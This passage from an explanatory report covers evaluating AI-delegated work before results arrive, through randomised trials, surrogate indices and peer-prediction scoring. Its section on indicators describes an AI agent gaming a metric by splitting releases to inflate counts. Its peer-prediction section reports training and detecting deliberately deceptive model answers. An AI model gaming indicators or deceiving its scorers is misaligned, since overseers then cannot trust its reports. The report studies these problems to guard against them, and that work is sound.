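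The company can rely less on such inferences if it saves what the agent read and the notes it made, so that the assessors can see as much of its evidence as possible. The assessment can also be split into two stages. First, the outside engineer reads the record and rates the agent's reasoning without seeing the outage log. Then the finance director releases the results. Everyone inside the company will know how the split went, but it should be fairly easy to find an outsider who does not.

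### When a buyer can create a comparison group

The company can use the record to check whether the agent's forecasts came true. To learn whether the split caused the result, it would need to estimate $Y(0)$, its costs without the split. The best estimates come from a comparison group planned in advance.

Random assignment is the most reliable way to create one. If chance decides who receives the advice, the two groups differ only by luck in everything else, so

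$$\bar{Y}_{\text{advice}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{no advice}}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the average of $Y(1)-Y(0)$. The method needs many separate units, and treating one must not change the results of another. Online shops meet these conditions easily. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) measured the effect of generative AI on sales through randomised experiments with millions of users and products on one retail platform.

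A buyer who has already decided to adopt a tool can still create a comparison group by giving it to some people later than others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how the Chinese retailer Alibaba did this with an AI assistant for customer-service staff. Alibaba randomly chose some of 5,940 employees with less than a year's service to use the assistant for four weeks in early 2024, and the whole group handled about 2.56 million chats in that time. The day after the trial ended, everyone got the assistant. Four weeks was long enough to measure how well people handle chats, but with no comparison group after that, the trial could not show whether staff who learn the job with an assistant are better or worse at it after a year.

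One compromise is to stagger the introduction. A chain of 40 shops might introduce an AI-written staffing plan in ten shops at a time, in random order, and compare each wave with the shops still waiting. Every shop eventually gets the plan, which makes the scheme easier to accept. But if staffing affects resignations only after a year, the last shops have to wait more than a year for the plan, and few managers will agree to that. The shops that started earlier cannot replace them as a comparison group, because their own results may still be changing.

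Sometimes events create staggered adoption. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) relies on the date when generative AI became widely available and on differences in how much various kinds of digital business use it. Like the comparison of Cursor adopters with other projects, this works only if nothing else made the groups' results diverge at the same time.

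None of these designs works for the payments company, because it has one program and one decision to make. Deciding by coin toss would give the company a single observation and nothing to compare it with. It also can't hold half the program back, because payouts and card approvals share 31 database tables and a fault in one can stop the other.

Staggering looks more promising, but comparing the two parts could mislead because they compete for the same engineers. Suppose the company splits off payouts first and leaves card approvals alone for a year. Each had 10 hours of outages last year and would have 10 again without any split (illustrative figures). The company moves its best engineers to payouts, where outages fall to 6 hours, while card approvals, now short of staff, have 13. The comparison suggests that splitting saves 7 hours, but total outages fell by only 1 hour, from 20 to 19.

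An industry association could in principle randomise the choice across fifty companies, but their heads of engineering would be very unlikely to agree. Without randomisation, the company has to use methods for judging a single decision with no comparison group.

### AI advice for 640 Kenyan businesses

A trial in Kenya shows that buyers who give the same kind of advice to many people can do much better. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses, including food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for a year. Most monthly profits were between about $15 and $340.

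The researchers did most of what the payments company's record requires, and also had a comparison group. They surveyed every business three times before the trial. On 21 August 2023 they publicly registered their analysis plan, including the main outcome, an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit. They then gave about half the owners, chosen at random, a WhatsApp business assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered most questions with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, so both groups received some help. Four more surveys followed over two months, and 97% of owners completed all of them.

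The repeated surveys matter because the income of small businesses swings widely. Let $m$ be the number of surveys before the trial, $r$ the number after it, and $\rho$ the correlation between a business's results in any two surveys. If the analysis adjusts for each business's average beforehand, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

$$\frac{1+(r-1)\rho}{r}-\frac{m\rho^2}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

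With four later surveys and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, this is 0.625 without a baseline and 0.25 with three baseline surveys. Those three surveys would help as much as recruiting two and a half times as many businesses.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimated effect was 0.05 or -0.01 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers limited extreme values. The trial was too small to detect an average gain of 3% or 4%, so a small benefit is still possible.

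The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose earlier results were below the median, the assistant lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.15). Among those above the median, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations, but the interval just includes zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version published in *Management Science*, states that low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant and that high performers may have gained over 15%.

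The researchers had registered three comparisons in advance: between strong and weak businesses, by gender, and by earlier use of ChatGPT. Only the first showed a difference. Their main estimate of that gap has a p-value of 0.013, which becomes 0.039 when multiplied by three to allow for the three comparisons. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their most cautious estimate has a p-value of 0.033, which becomes 0.099 and misses the threshold. The gap is probably real, but another trial is needed to confirm it.

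#### Why reading the advice would not have shown the harm

An expert reading the assistant's messages would have had little chance of spotting which owners it would harm. Owners of weak and strong businesses asked about the same subjects and received answers of almost the same length, averaging 168 and 166 words respectively. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the text of the advice whether the recipient's business was weak or strong. It was right 48.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time.

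The owners differed in what they did. They received 24 suggestions on average and had to choose among them. Owners of weak businesses who had the assistant were 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to report discounting or advertising, which lose money if sales don't rise enough. Owners of strong businesses reported more specific changes. One internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and another owner found a way to get power during blackouts. The same message advising a discount can help one food stall and ruin another.

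Nobody could have seen the harm in a single business's accounts either. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, weak businesses differed from one another by about 0.27 standard deviations even after adjusting for earlier results, which is three times the assistant's effect. If someone compared a weak business that had the assistant with a similar one that didn't, the one with the assistant would have done worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. An owner whose profits fell by a tenth that autumn could just as easily have blamed the weather or a new competitor.

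The explanation based on owners' choices is less certain than the result itself because it came from an exploratory analysis after the trial. It also wasn't the researchers' first explanation. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the harm to weak businesses asking about harder problems. In the later version, they found no meaningful difference in the questions and attributed the harm to which advice owners chose. The main estimates, from the analysis registered in August 2023, did not change between the drafts.

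The trial also used a 2023 model, relied on owners' reports of their income, and stopped after two months. A current model might give better advice or ask more about the business before answering, but an owner would still have to decide which suggestions to follow.

#### A newer trial with startups

*Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports a larger effect. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial. The three researchers randomly gave some of 515 fast-growing startups information on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the comparison group.

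This trial tested advice about using AI rather than advice from an AI. It still shows that a trial can detect the effect of open-ended business advice when the effect is large enough. But the revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so an average of 1.9 does not mean that a typical startup nearly doubled its revenue. The same three researchers have registered another trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), which randomly varies how much new ventures know about AI and how strongly they are encouraged to use it. It is due to end on 30 December 2026.

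*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the Kenyan trial's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, advises organisations to check whether AI changes people's decisions, and whether those decisions work out better for some users than for others. The payments company can do a small version of this by also noting in its record, as the work proceeds, which of the agent's recommendations the engineers followed, changed or dropped. If the agent advised splitting off payouts first but the engineers began with fraud checks because that team had time, the costs two years later are partly the result of a plan the agent never proposed.

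## Using early indicators in place of the final result

Good records and comparison groups make a later judgment fairer, but the buyer still has to wait for it. Within six months, the payments company will know how often its teams release updates and how quickly they repair faults. If it uses those figures to predict its costs over two years, they are early indicators, which statisticians call surrogates.

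Medical regulators also use surrogates, with mixed results. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved this way. The diabetes drug Jardiance lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab cleared plaque from the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

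### How the surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the later result. Their method needs two sets of data. The past data contain early measures $S$ and the later result $Y$, but need not show who received the treatment. The new data contain the treatment $W$ (1 for treated cases, 0 for the rest) and the same early measures, but $Y$ does not exist yet. Both can include background facts $X$ that the treatment cannot change, such as a company's size beforehand. The method then has three steps:

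1. In the past data, fit a formula for the expected later result, given the early measures and the background: $\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,X=x]$.
2. Put each new case's early measures and background into the formula. The answer, a prediction of that case's later result, is its surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated cases from the average index of the treated ones, adjusting for background if nobody assigned the treatment at random.

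If the formula is a weighted sum with weights $\gamma$, and treatment was random, the estimate is simply

$$\hat\tau=\gamma\cdot(\bar S_1-\bar S_0),$$

the treatment's effect on each early measure multiplied by that measure's weight.

The payments company has no untreated twin, so suppose that some similar companies with single programs share their figures, and that a consultancy has records of a hundred older software projects. Let $Y$ be the percentage of the two-year software budget that a company saves. Six months after the split, the figures might look like this (all illustrative):

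| Early measure | Payments company against the others | Weight from past projects | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per week | 5 more | 0.6 points per release | 3 points |
| Hours to repair a fault | 2 fewer | 0.5 points per hour | 1 point |

The index predicts that the split will save 4 points, eighteen months before anyone can add up the actual costs.

### What has to be true

The prediction equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold. In the table, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $P$ records whether a case belongs to the past or the new data.

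| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding | $W\perp (Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1))\mid X$ | Among new cases with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would have done with or without it |
| Surrogacy | $W\perp Y\mid S,X$ | Among new cases with the same early measures and background, treated and untreated cases can expect the same later results |
| Comparability | $P\perp Y\mid S,X$ | The same early measures and background go with the same later results in the past and new data |

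Random assignment rules out confounding. The payments company can't rely on that, because companies that choose to split their programs probably differ from those that don't.

Surrogacy is harder to achieve. It fails if the treatment affects the later result by a route that the early measures miss. Even if they capture every route, it can fail when something else affects both the early measures and the later result. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) give the example of a streaming service in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. Subscribers with a lot of free time watch more and also renew more often. A formula fitted to their records attributes to viewing some renewals that are due to free time, so it overstates the benefit of any change that gets people to watch more. Similarly, strong engineering teams release software often and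 have few outages, but splitting a program can make an average team release more often without making it a strong one.

Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures, since together they are more likely to cover all the routes. But they prove that the three assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets the method uses, so the buyer can discover that one has failed only after seeing later results for at least some treated cases.

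### When the indicator improves and the result gets worse

Suppose the split has one more effect, which neither early measure picks up. Each payment now passes through several services, some payments appear in one service's records and not in another's, and staff spend much of the second year reconciling them. If that costs 6 points, the true effect is

$$\tau=\underbrace{4}_{\text{through the early measures}}+\underbrace{(-6)}_{\text{direct effect}}=-2.$$

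The company expects to save 4% of its budget but loses 2%. Adding a million past projects to the consultancy's records would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 4%.

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves an indicator, and better values of that indicator are associated with better results, but the treatment makes the result worse. Aducanumab was a milder failure because it didn't help patients, but later results didn't show that it made their disease worse.

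*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the indicator must go with better results. The treatment must not lower the indicator's distribution anywhere. Among cases with the same indicator value, treated cases must do at least as well as untreated ones. The payments example breaks only the last condition, which nobody could have checked after six months.

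The paradox can occur without a direct effect. Bibaut and colleagues imagine a change to a streaming service that leads loyal subscribers to watch much more and those close to cancelling to watch slightly less. Total viewing rises, but subscriptions fall.

Hsiao and colleagues propose a way to judge how serious the risk is. They take an older study that measured both the indicator and the result, generate many altered versions of the relationship it found between them, and calculate how often the new treatment would be harmful. If only extreme changes in the relationship produce harm, the conclusion is fairly safe. The payments company could do a rough version on paper. Its predicted gain is 4 points, so a hidden loss of more than 4 points would reverse the conclusion. Its engineers may find it easier to judge whether a loss that large is plausible than to estimate the loss exactly.

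### Three tests against known results

#### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. Their new case was Riverside county, where a randomised trial had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. They fitted the formula on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the programme. They then used the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments to predict the programme's effect in Riverside over nine years.

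The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, and the index predicted 6.1. The average effect in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, but the benefit faded, so assuming that it would last would have given too high an estimate. The index also cut the standard error by 35%, because a predicted result leaves out the variation in later employment that early measures cannot explain.

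This is a good result, but "six quarters in place of nine years" makes it sound slightly better than it is, because the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average. They contribute $11.7\times 6/36\approx 2$ points, nearly a third of the total effect, so the index had to predict only the rest. Nobody in the 1980s would have known that six quarters were enough, either. With three quarters of data, the index predicted only 4.2 points.

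Athey and colleagues tested comparability directly, and it failed. Among people with the same early record and background, those in Riverside later worked about 1 percentage point less than those elsewhere. The estimate may still have been accurate because a constant gap makes the prediction too high by the same amount for treated and untreated people, so it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. A gap that grew with early success would not cancel out. If comparability is not assumed, the same data are compatible with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points. Without surrogacy, the range is −18.6 to 12.4. Most of the index's precision therefore comes from the assumptions, and most uses have no nine-year trial to check them against.

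#### Product changes at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers many more cases. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. The researchers used 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days. Their early measures were daily readings of the same outcome they wanted to predict.

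On average, the predictions had almost no bias. They led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day data about 95% of the time, but that figure makes the method look better than it is because few versions succeed. Of the versions the index selected for launch, 79% were winners at 63 days (precision), and the index identified 65% of all winners (recall). Together, these figures imply that at most about a tenth of versions won, so never launching anything would have been the right decision at least 90% of the time. More reassuringly, the index never selected a version that was significantly harmful in the 63-day data.

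Netflix can tolerate missing a third of the winners. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more short tests would make up for the loss, and Netflix could run far more than that because each test would last two weeks instead of two months. But the payments company can't make up for a wrong answer by splitting its program again.

#### Nine trials in developing countries

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a harder test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. They hid the later results, predicted them from earlier surveys in ten ways, and compared the predictions with the actual results.

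All ten versions of the index underestimated the effects on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average true effect was only 0.105, so the index's estimates averaged little more than half the true size at best. In eight of the nine trials, the estimates were closer to zero than the true effects. Their standard errors were about half the size of those from the real long-term results, so the estimates were precise despite being biased.

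Bernard and colleagues think the main cause is missing surrogates, meaning routes to the later result that the early surveys did not measure. They fitted each formula on the untreated people in the same trial, so a difference between past and new cases is an unlikely alternative explanation. They suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but that works only for beneficial treatments. If the method shrinks effects towards zero, it will also understate harm, which a buyer would most want to know about.

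The bias can also go the other way. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers past data in which people made further investments after the early measures. The formula attributes the gains from those investments to the early measures, so it exaggerates the effect of a new treatment. The consultancy's records could easily have this problem if managers gave extra engineers to projects that started well. A buyer therefore can't correct the index by always adjusting it in the same direction.

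### Why companies still run long experiments

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. Most thought changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. They also found that elaborate indices often do no better than an early reading of the outcome itself, as in the Netflix test. Managers trust a simple indicator more because someone can explain why it moved.

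Early indicators sometimes move in the opposite direction from the final result. When Facebook began sending users only the notifications most relevant to them, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Both companies had improved quality, but users took time to notice. A better software design may also look worse at first, while engineers are still learning it.

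Both of those companies found out because they kept their experiments running. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment, and several of their reasons apply to any buyer:

- A company cannot check an index without later results from at least some cases. Even a few are useful for this, although fitting an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components.
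- An index works best on the kind of change it came from. One that predicts the effect of new notifications can mislead about a new ranking of posts, and it goes out of date as the notifications change.
- Companies stop bad experiments early, so they have less evidence about how well an index predicts harm.
- Some effects keep growing. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year.

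These are experts' opinions, backed by examples that companies chose to publish, and the participants said that systematic evidence is scarce. Most of their experience is with small changes. They warned that an early measurement of the outcome can predict the final result poorly after a radical change to a product, and splitting a program is a radical change for the engineers who work on it.

A split also keeps affecting costs after the six months the company spends measuring its indicators. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* develops a method for such continuing treatments that includes the treatment itself in the prediction. The paper finds that this method beat existing ones in two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users.

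*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against the usual assumptions from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability both held, and the relationship were linear, the formula linking early and later treatment effects would match the one linking early and later outcomes among untreated users. The two formulas clearly differed ($p=0.00002$). The paper's alternative method predicts a new experiment's later effect from past experiments with similar early effects. It was more accurate than the simplified surrogate methods it was compared with, but it needs a collection of finished experiments, which hardly anyone has for software redesigns.

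### Choosing indicators and checking them

This evidence suggests that the payments company should start by measuring the costs it cares about over the first six months, such as hosting bills, outage hours and engineers' repair time. It should then ask how the split could lose money without affecting any of those figures, and add a measure for each answer. A monthly count of payments that two services record differently would have exposed the hidden 6-point cost in the example.

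The next step is to try the indicators on old cases with known results. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did this before adopting a new indicator. It chose 123 past tests that resembled the ones it planned to run, and compared the gains it would have made by following the old indicator with those from following the new one. This tests whether an indicator leads to good decisions, which matters more to a buyer than whether it correlates with the result. The payments company has no such history, but the consultancy could hide the final costs of its past projects and see how often six months of data would have led to the right choice.

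An indicator can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 experiments using data from a video app. Early viewing figures pointed in the right direction overall in 29 of them, but 68% of the readings for particular groups of users pointed the other way. Some of this was probably noise, because the data covered only about 7,000 people. Still, as in the Kenyan trial, an average can hide harm to one group, so groups are worth checking separately.

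As actual costs come in, the company should rely less on the indicators. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies experiments that measure both an early indicator and the real outcome, when the outcome is too noisy to settle the matter alone. Chou combines the two estimated effects as

$$a\hat P+(1-a)\hat Y,$$

where $\hat P$ is the effect on the indicator and $\hat Y$ the effect on the outcome. The best weight $a$ is larger for a better indicator and smaller for a larger experiment. By the same reasoning, eighteen months of invoices should count for more than a forecast from the first six.

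### When an AI does the work

None of the three tests involved work by an AI agent. The two problems below are inferences from how the index works, and no study described here has measured how large they are for delegated AI work.

#### Old formulas and new workers

The consultancy's formula is based on projects done by people. Human teams may have managed five extra releases a week only after separating their code cleanly, and that separation also saved money later. An AI coding agent can write and release small changes quickly even in a badly organised program. If an extra weekly release from an agent is worth 0.1 points instead of 0.6, the same early figures imply a saving of 1.5 points instead of 4, before counting any hidden costs.

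With a weighted sum and no confounding, the error in the index is

$$\tau-\hat\tau=\delta+(\gamma_{\text{new}}-\gamma_{\text{past}})\cdot(\bar S_1-\bar S_0),$$

where $\delta$ is the direct effect that the early measures miss. Athey and colleagues derive a more general version. The last term multiplies the change in the weights by the early gain, so old weights do the most damage when the early figures improve the most. AI agents are likely to cause exactly this, because they speed up the activities that companies find easy to count. The open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, for example, soon lost their early gain in output but kept the more complex code.

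If the later result takes two years, a new formula fitted on AI projects will describe AI systems that are at least two years old, and current systems may work quite differently. Indicators close to the final result should transfer better. For example, a euro on a hosting bill costs the company the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code, although a low bill in the first six months may still be a weaker predictor of the second year's bill than it used to be.

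#### Improving the number instead of the result

An agent that knows the indicators may improve them without improving anything else. Sigerson and colleagues describe a human version, which they call metric gaming. A platform finds that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The 7-day figure rises, but the notification gives no one a lasting reason to return. Amudala connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

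An AI agent could do the same to the payments company by splitting every release in two. The number of releases would double, and the formula would predict a large saving from a change that saves nothing. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If its instructions or training reward more releases, splitting them is the easiest way to get more.

Using several indicators makes it harder to score well without doing the real work, especially if the indicators are difficult to improve together. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks but does not make people interested in the product. Counting time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks reduces the error.

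The company can also tell the agent its goal, a lower total cost over two years, without saying which early measures it will use. The finance director can list them in a sealed part of the record before the work starts. A capable agent may still guess some of them, since most engineering departments count releases and repair times, so the outside engineer should also pick a few dozen releases at random and check whether each one changed anything that mattered to customers or staff. If many did not, the company should drop the release count from its forecast, even if it predicted savings well in the past.

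## Scoring answers against other answers when the truth is not yet known

Early indicators take months to arrive. When the agent delivers its report, the payments company can collect only more opinions, from other engineers or AI models. It could pay reviewers to read the report carefully, but it would struggle to tell a careful review from a careless one without an outcome to check them against. Peer prediction methods address this by scoring each answer on how it relates to other reviewers' answers. They are designed so that careful, honest reviewers earn the most. When the reviewers are AI models, the score can serve as a reward in training.

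### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme pays reviewers when they agree. Suppose two reviewers call each of the company's design proposals "good" or "bad". When both are honest, both say "good" with probability 0.5, both say "bad" with probability 0.2, and they disagree with probability 0.3, equally often in each direction. At one euro per agreement, honesty earns each of them €0.70 per proposal on average. If both say "good" every time without reading anything, each earns €1 per proposal.

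Paying for agreement can fail even if nobody coordinates. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) imagine a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. A buyer paid for agreement therefore does better by reporting "good" even after a bad experience, so the scheme suppresses the reports that would warn others.

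### The original repair

Miller and colleagues proposed instead that the organiser use each person's report to forecast another person's report, then pay the first person according to the forecast's accuracy. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, such as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the second person's report.

In the product example, an honest report of "bad" produces a forecast of 54% "good" and 46% "bad". A false report of "good" produces a forecast of 71% and 29%. The person who had the bad experience knows that the first forecast is right, so they expect

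$$0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46\approx -0.69$$

from honesty and

$$0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29\approx -0.75$$

from lying. Adding a constant makes the payments positive, and multiplying them by a large enough number makes it worth the effort to form an opinion. Miller and colleagues had delayed results in mind, among other cases. They point out that an outcome may arrive too late to motivate the people who are rating now.

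The method requires the organiser to know how likely each level of quality is and how reports depend on quality. Raters must hold the same beliefs. Their experiences must be independent of one another once the quality is fixed, and different experiences must lead to different forecasts. Raters must care only about their expected payment, although a large enough payment can outweigh a known conflict of interest.

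Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. But it isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone in the product example always reports "good", each scores $\ln 0.71\approx-0.34$, which is better than the average of −0.63 for honesty. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing whom to compare only after the reports arrive, and calling in an outside expert if the reports look suspicious. They also show how raters can fund one another's payments so that the raters cannot all gain by colluding.

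### Asking people what others will say

An organiser rarely knows all those probabilities. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to manage without them: asking people what they expect others to say, or collecting answers to many similar questions.

Drazen Prelec took the first approach in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. A respondent $r$ who gives answer $k$ scores

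$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j^r}{\bar x_j},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, $y_j^r$ is the respondent's own prediction, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers, an idea that reciprocal scoring applies to forecasters.

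Suppose 200 engineers say whether the payments company should split its program. All of them predict that 20% will say no, but 30% do. On the first part of the score, "no" gets $\ln(0.30/0.20)=0.41$ and "yes" gets $\ln(0.70/0.80)=-0.13$, even though most of the engineers said yes.

Honest answers tend to score well because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An engineer who privately opposes the split should expect opposition to be more common than the group predicts, and so should expect "no" to score well. The argument requires respondents to share prior beliefs, but the organiser need not know them. It also requires a very large group, strictly an infinite one. A later version works for small groups, but *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) notes that people can earn its maximum reward by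 all giving the same answer.

MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists applications to medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting. The payments company could use the serum to learn what engineers sincerely think about the split, which is useful if some of them hide unfashionable views. The company would still need another way to check whether the engineers are right.

### Subtracting blind agreement

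Dasgupta and Ghosh took the second approach, using many tasks. Their method rewards two reviewers for agreeing on the same task, then subtracts the rate at which their answers match on different tasks. That rate shows how much they would agree even if neither looked at the work.

In the example with two reviewers, each honestly says "good" about 65% of proposals. One reviewer's answer on one proposal therefore matches the other's answer on a different proposal with probability $0.65^2+0.35^2=0.545$. Honesty earns

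$$0.7-0.545=0.155.$$

If both always say "good", their answers match on every pair of proposals, so they earn $1-1=0$. Flipping a coin also earns zero on average.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof covers questions with two possible answers. The tasks must be independent and look alike in advance, and reviewers must not know which ones the organiser will compare. The proof also assumes that reviewers who try are right at least half the time, and that those who don't try can only guess. Under these conditions, reviewers earn the most in the equilibrium where they all try and report honestly, and the organiser needs only a few reviews of each task.

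With more than two possible answers, subtracting blind agreement may not be enough. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it 1 or 2. Both can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves 1 or 2. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues looked for this problem in 325,523 student assessments from 17 online courses (*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, 2016). The condition that rules it out held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

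The correlated agreement mechanism rewards matching answers and also different answers that tend to occur together, such as 1 and 2. The organiser must know which pairs those are, or estimate them from a large number of reports. No other strategy then earns a higher reward than honesty, and ignoring the work earns a strictly lower one. Some other strategies that use the reviewer's opinion may tie with honesty, but *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is the only best reply to an honest partner if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the others.

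The payments company has only one program to split. It could ask reviewers to judge 40 separate claims in the report, but a claim about database tables is very different from a claim about next year's outages. A company that commissions hundreds of similar proposals comes much closer to meeting the assumptions.

### Using language models to score other models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers from language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's exact answer, first without help and then after reading a different participant's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer the expert reads (the source) and $A_t$ is the one it predicts (the target), the source scores

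$$\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t).$$

The method repeats this for every pair of participants and averages the results. The expert never has to decide whether an answer is correct. Its prompt includes three earlier questions with the participants' answers, so it can learn how they usually respond.

#### The theorem and its relaxation

When everyone is honest, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers. The data processing inequality implies that distorting an answer can't increase this mutual information. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The theorem requires all participants and experts to share one prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is.

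The guarantee about other equilibria also depends on the expert noticing how participants behave. In the two-reviewer example, honest reviewers earn about 0.057 on this score, using natural logarithms. Reviewers who always say "good" earn zero once the expert has learned to expect it. If the expert still assumes each "good" is honest, these reviewers earn 0.17, three times as much as honest ones.

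Qiu and colleagues consider the shared prior unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. Priors may differ if they are independent draws from one population and their disagreements are bounded. With enough participants $n$ and experts $m$, no participant can then expect to gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by lying alone. Both numbers must be at least

$$\frac{16B}{\epsilon}\ln\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}+\frac{a}{\delta}\right),$$

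where $a$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $B$ is the sum of two limits: $I_0$, on how strongly two answers can be associated under any one prior, and $L_0$, on how far priors can disagree.

This can require a very large group. Suppose a question has four options and everyone gives each option at least a 1% chance, whatever answer they have just read. Then $I_0$ and $L_0$ are each at most $\ln 97\approx4.6$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 7,500 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller groups may well work, but the theorem doesn't cover the main training experiment, which had four participants and one expert.

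#### Training with a very small expert

The researchers used 37,079 questions from existing tests in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and reading comprehension. Every question had a known answer, which they hid from the scoring method and used only to measure accuracy. None of the questions concerned a delayed outcome.

The training experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Training it on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer whichever had the higher peer prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter model judge, a language model that reads an answer and rates its quality directly.

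#### Comparing peer prediction with model judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deliberately false but convincing ones. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger than the experts, and tended to improve as the size gap grew. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the source's answer, which helps it more if honest and misleads it more if false.

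Some of their other results don't fit this pattern well. Across one set of comparisons, peer prediction gave the honest version of a model the higher score on 44% to 81% of questions. The best result came from a larger expert, with 7 billion parameters, scoring smaller participants with 1.5 billion.

A buyer also needs to know whether scores correlate with correctness, since an honest answer can be wrong. The next table shows this correlation for experts and judges of different sizes.

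| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
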